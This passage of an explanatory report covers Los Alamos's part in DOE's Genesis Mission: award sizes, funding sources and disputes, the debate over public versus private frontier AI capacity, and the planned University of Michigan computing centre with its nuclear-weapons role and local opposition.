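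Los Alamos is also a partner in BIND, a Livermore project to design proteins that pick out particular metals. The team will use protein databases, laboratory measurements and quantum-mechanical calculations to design the proteins, then make and test them. It will start with the rare earth elements used in strong magnets.

All of these are small projects. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026) gives the total budget for a nine-month Phase I award as $500,000 to $750,000, which DOE usually pays to the institution leading the team. Seven awards are worth $3.5 million to $5.25 million, some of which Los Alamos may have to share with partners. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of the laboratory's annual budget of several billion dollars. Its share of the 19 other projects would add to this, but probably not enough to make the total a significant part of that budget.

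Phase II awards are much larger, at $6 million to $15 million over three years, so the smallest is worth more than all seven Los Alamos awards together. The Department of Energy announced 12 of them, worth $159 million in total, on 8 October. Los Alamos leads none of the first nine projects listed in the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Universities lead six, and a fusion company, Fermilab and Lawrence Berkeley lead the others. Los Alamos's Phase I teams can compete for Phase II grants in later rounds if Congress provides the money.

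### Where the money comes from

DOE announced its first $320 million of Genesis awards in December 2025, including the money for the science cloud and the model consortium. Some of this funding predated the programme, as DOE had opened a few of the competitions in 2024. The department then set aside $293.76 million for the 2026 competition, for a total of about $614 million.

In a July 2025 budget law, Congress had given DOE $150 million in new money for civilian AI, mainly to prepare scientific data for training, and had given NNSA $115 million to use AI in its own work. Los Alamos is an obvious candidate for part of NNSA's share. Even if DOE spent all $150 million on the two rounds of awards, about $464 million had to come from elsewhere. IFP found that most of the funding came from DOE's regular budget or from the laboratories' discretionary LDRD money.

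In July 2026 the White House announced a much larger figure, "more than $5 billion". It covers grants, datasets and research facilities that more than 15 federal agencies have committed to contribute, so it is not a budget for DOE's laboratories. The White House did not publish a breakdown with the announcement, so it is unclear how much of the total is new money, or how much is cash.

### The dispute over diverted funds

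Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Wright at the June hearing that the programme imposed a "Genesis tax" on DOE's other research. Wright replied that it took nothing from the Office of Science's research programmes because AI tools are useful in every field. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil also rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds.

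Wright's argument works for a physicist who already wanted AI tools, but not for one whose experiment loses its grant to an AI project. The funding sources IFP identified give Foster's charge some support, because regular research money spent on Genesis cannot also pay for other work. But they do not show how much work was displaced, and programmes that DOE had already planned and then moved under the Genesis name may have displaced nothing. For Los Alamos, the issue is partly about the laboratory's own spending, because it was already using its discretionary funds for AI before Genesis existed.

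The administration's 2027 budget request intensified the dispute. It would cut the Office of Science by 13%, to $7.14 billion, and its biological and environmental research by 54%, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). DOE also wanted to use $1.2 billion in unspent funds for hydrogen projects to pay for a new Office of AI and Quantum. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, argued that Genesis should be part of a wider research portfolio and not replace other agencies' work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

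Most of the requested $1.2 billion would have supported three AI supercomputers, Lux at Oak Ridge and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne, so Los Alamos would have gained little directly. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November, Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices, roughly a fifth of the annual sum in the original FASST bill. As of early December, Congress had not agreed on a final figure, and DOE was operating under a stopgap funding law due to expire on 11 December.

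"We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson in November. He has also asked Congress for a bipartisan law to make the programme permanent, and told Axios he was discussing one with members of both chambers. Without such a law, a future president could end the Genesis Mission by revoking Trump's order, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

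## The dispute over public and private frontier AI capacity

Los Alamos has its own supercomputers but relies on OpenAI for its most capable AI model, and the Genesis Mission relies on companies for computing and models. Some people in and around the government want it to own more of this technology, including the models. Others think the government is too far behind industry and should get what it needs from companies.

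### The case for public capacity

Jason Pruet, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, compared AI with physics after the Second World War in an interview for the laboratory's magazine (Dickman, *Q&A with Jason Pruet*, 2025). Physicists then needed giant accelerators to study energetic particles. No university could afford one, and Los Alamos could not do the science without the universities, so the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of DOE, paid for facilities such as the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Pruet said that government support for big science had eroded since then, and that investing in AI infrastructure could "revitalize that pact".

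His main evidence was cost. A typical university might have 50 or 100 GPUs, he said, while Venado had about 2,500, and no university had the "exascale-class machines needed to run the latest AI models". This gap matters much more for training a model than for running one. A university with 100 Hopper GPUs could run several copies of a trillion-parameter model if the developer released the parameters.

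Pruet warned that leaving everything to private industry "could lead us to a very different country", but he did not go as far as saying that the government must lead. He said companies were so far ahead that partnership with them was "the only possible path", and he wanted public investment alongside theirs, with universities sharing the machines. His example was Venado, but five months later it was on a classified network.

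The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, wanted much more public ownership. Its position paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, called for "publicly-provided, -owned and -operated" cloud computing, data and model development, and for regulating private AI companies like public utilities. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, quotes the paper at length in notes on FASST.

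The Vanderbilt paper argued partly for independence from contractors, who could withhold a critical service because their leaders disagreed with government policy. It cited Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine as a warning. It also argued that officials who build AI themselves would be better at judging what contractors offer. On safety, it argued that if a model develops dangerous abilities, publicly accountable staff in a closed, classified facility should be the first to deal with them, rather than company engineers with a product to sell.

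### The practical objections

Lockwood left NERSC, a DOE computing centre in California, for Microsoft, and now works for VAST Data, which sells data systems to AI companies and research centres. He therefore has experience in both public and private computing, and a commercial interest in the outcome of the dispute.

Lockwood thinks the Vanderbilt plan would fail first on staffing. He wrote that its "more affordable mission-driven staff" do not exist in AI, and that the government would have to pay some researchers more than it pays the president to compete with industry. Los Alamos has a little more freedom over pay than a federal agency because a contractor employs its scientists, but it probably can't match OpenAI's salaries either. Lockwood also pointed to unreliable budgets. When Congress fails to pass one, a government machine may sit idle for days or weeks, which no company with a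 data centre full of GPUs would tolerate.

He objects that training public frontier models would duplicate, at great expense, what companies already do. A rough calculation supports him. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters, trained on ten trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If each of Venado's 2,560 GPUs sustained 400 trillion operations a second, training would occupy the whole machine for almost two years. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need fewer operations, but Venado is still too small to keep up with companies that release new models every few months.

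Running AI well also takes practice. At a supercomputing conference in November 2026, Lockwood spoke to nobody from a scientific computing centre who seemed as ready for AI agents as industry was (*SC'26 recap*, 2026). Researchers had started using coding agents on shared machines before most centres had prepared for them. One Harvard study found that agents called file utilities 49 times as often as people did, which can slow the file system for everyone. Lockwood's account is one visitor's impression of a large conference, and Los Alamos, which has built its own agents, may be better prepared than most.

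IFP reached a milder conclusion than Lockwood. It noted that industry had put more than $100 billion into new AI data centres; DOE's Genesis awards come to less than 1% of that. Given the difference, it suggested that DOE might do better to coordinate research and reduce the risks for others than to try to lead alone in computing. It advised the department to concentrate on basic science, classified research and national problems such as the electrical grid, and to build a new model only where it adds something, for example by releasing the parameters openly or using the laboratories' specialist knowledge.

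### Which work needs government machines

The case for public computing capacity is clearest for weapons simulations. The data and programs are secret, the work goes on for decades, and few commercial customers want computers designed for it. Even Lockwood, in his notes on government and AI, leaves high-precision scientific computing to the government. The government needs to control these machines more than to own them. It could rent a computer if it controlled the building, the network and the people with access.

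Many other jobs need only a copy of a company's model. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, said in January 2026 that language models were useful for classified work because the records of nuclear tests are "voluminous and hard for any single person to kind of absorb", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026). A model can search and summarise those records without being trained on them, as long as it runs on a classified network. Scientists can use a model in the company's data centre to write ordinary software or review published papers.

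The government can use secret data in AI without training its own frontier model. Companies cannot train on records they are not allowed to see, but a laboratory can tune an existing model on those records or train a smaller one for a particular job. IFP expects many of the Genesis challenges to need such purpose-built models because general language models alone will not be enough. Building them requires secure computers and good data, but far less computing power than a frontier developer needs.

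The best reason for the government to train a frontier model is to study how its abilities develop. Pruet cited a colleague, Juston Moore, who thinks the first nation to understand AI models scientifically would gain a great strategic advantage. Researchers who have only a finished model can't change its training data and see whether a dangerous ability disappears. They can do this with smaller models, but some abilities may appear only in large ones.

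Lockwood replies that companies will own the most capable models anyway, so the government needs their cooperation to make those models safer. This is persuasive, but it depends on companies giving researchers enough access. The government would have a better idea of what to ask for if it had trained even one large model itself. It could learn this without matching every commercial release, which supports training an occasional research model rather than building the full public alternative that Vanderbilt proposed.

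### The difference in scale

"50 MW sounds big to the government, but it's not for industry," Lockwood wrote. A computing centre planned by Los Alamos and the University of Michigan would use that much power when it opens and up to 100 megawatts later. About 15 miles from its site, Oracle and OpenAI are building a $43 billion data centre, according to Bridge Michigan. In 2025 the local utility, DTE, sought approval to supply that project with about 1.4 gigawatts, 28 times the university centre's opening load and 14 times its maximum.

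The University of Michigan makes a similar comparison to reassure neighbours, saying its centre will use less than a tenth of the energy of commercial data centres. This is fair for the largest AI sites, but many ordinary data centres use less than 100 megawatts.

Electrical power is only a rough guide to AI capacity. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, and the two sites will open at different times. Los Alamos would also use part of its share for high-precision simulations, on hardware that may not suit AI well. The university will not decide the centre's computing power until the design phase, a spokesperson said in Epperson's *U-M's proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization* (2026). Costs are also hard to compare, because it is unclear how much of the centre's $1.25 billion budget would pay for computers, usually the largest expense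 in an AI data centre.

### Dependence on suppliers

The government depends on industry even when it owns the supercomputer. Los Alamos depends on HPE and NVIDIA for its machines. NVIDIA and its competitors rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, as Lockwood pointed out. A model the government trained would need the same chips. DOE has reduced its dependence on NVIDIA a little by choosing AMD for Lux, but AMD is also a TSMC customer.

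Los Alamos runs its copy of OpenAI's model on a classified network, so a disagreement with the company would not stop work immediately, though the laboratory would lose access to newer versions. Agreements with several developers would give the laboratory more protection, as would testing openly released models that could replace OpenAI's.

Lockwood doubted that a major technology company would withhold a critical product from the government over politics. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that the government can also disrupt the relationship. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. It is unclear whether the designation affected DOE's laboratories.

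### The Michigan computing centre

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos announced their centre in December 2024. It is an attempt to build public capacity with a university, as Pruet proposed, though most of that capacity would be for classified work. The partners first promoted it as a centre for AI, but the university now calls it a "research computing center". Michigan Engineering's *U Michigan announces most advanced AI research complex* (2025) gave 2026 as the expected start of construction. The university now expects to start building in late 2027.

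The full plan includes a federal facility of 240,000 square feet and an academic one of about 50,000, where university researchers would do unclassified work and publish their results. According to ExchangeMonitor, the plan in early 2026 was for two computers needing 55 megawatts in total, with one reserved for restricted data on nuclear weapons.

| Source of money | Planned amount | Share of total |
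|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $300 million | 24% |
| University of Michigan, direct contribution | $220 million | 18% |
| Financing arranged by the university | $630 million | 50% |
| State of Michigan | $100 million | 8% |

On these figures, Los Alamos would pay about a quarter of the cost and occupy about five sixths of the space. How the cost is actually split depends on who repays the $630 million. If the laboratory repays it, for instance through rent, it would pay most of the cost.

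Even the laboratory's $300 million is uncertain. Giella (2026) reports in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* that the university's president, Domenico Grasso, has said Los Alamos has not committed any funds. A laboratory spokesperson told Giella that the classified centre was not in NNSA's budget plans for future years, and that any funding would need a separate agreement. The university is still moving ahead with the building, even though Los Alamos would be its main user.

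On 11 August 2026 the University of Michigan chose a 144-acre site on Textile Road in Ypsilanti Township, beside the Huron River. Township leaders had earlier said they preferred Willow Run, an old industrial site nearby, but the university said that building there could spread existing contamination. By August the township's attorney, Doug Winters, opposed any location in the township. He could do little through planning rules, because Michigan's constitution gives public universities autonomy that exempts them from local zoning, as Michigan Public's *University of Michigan chooses site for controversial "computing center" near Ypsilanti* explains.

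Officials said they learned of the decision by text message moments before the public announcement. The township is also poorer than the surrounding county, with a per capita income of $36,000 compared with $53,000, and some opponents call the choice environmental racism. Other objections concern noise, generator emissions and the river, as Allnutt reported in *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project* (2026).

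The university has answered many of the environmental complaints. It will pay for a separate electrical substation, limit backup generators to a tenth of the centre's load, and take no water from the river. It estimated that the centre could use up to 650,000 gallons of water a day at full size, but is considering cooling systems that would need much less. It expects the project to create about 300 construction jobs and more than 200 permanent research posts. A representative of the electricians' union spoke in favour of the project.

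The university says that the site will hold no nuclear material and manufacture nothing, and describes the weapons research there as "nuclear stewardship" of existing warheads. In a July 2026 letter to Representative Debbie Dingell, Grasso and Mason described the research more broadly, writing that it could serve the laboratory's "core mission of providing nuclear deterrence options for the U.S. military". Michigan Public reports that officials have also confirmed that Los Alamos will use its computers to support plutonium pit production elsewhere.

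These assurances do not address the concern that better simulations could help the United States design new weapons. Stewart Prager, a physicist at Princeton, and Dylan Spaulding, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Epperson that stewardship now supported new designs as well as the maintenance of old warheads. Steve Ceccio, who leads the project for the university, described maintenance and design as "a continuum of activities". Prager and Spaulding doubted the township's claim that the centre would become a target for foreign enemies.

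Joy Rohde, a historian at the university, describes a less flattering post-war precedent than Pruet's accelerators in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (2026). The university opened the Willow Run Laboratories in 1946 for largely classified military research. In the 1950s a faculty committee could not agree on "any basic justification" for the university's role, but decided that the money was too good to give up and recommended closer ties between the laboratories and the faculty. The university then offered grants for basic research with possible uses in combat surveillance, and even philosophers and psychologists reframed their work to qualify.

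Rohde expects the new centre to pull research towards weapons in a similar way. This is hard to predict from one case, since the academic facility would be separate and open to many subjects. Her point about oversight is stronger. A university committee with security clearances reviewed the work at Willow Run, whereas officials now admit that the university probably won't know what Los Alamos does in its part of the centre. Pruet's accelerators gave universities access to the government's machines, but most of this centre would be closed to them.

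On 19 November 2026 the university's regents voted 7–1 to approve $785 million for construction. The first building would cover 125,000 square feet, and the centre could later grow to up to 300,000 (Gault, *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On*, 2026). The township says it will sue (Samilton, *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township*, 2026). State legislators have also introduced a bill to end the university's exemption from zoning. Environmental studies are due to continue until March 2027. The centre would open in 2030 according to the university's published timetable, or in 2031 according to Giella.
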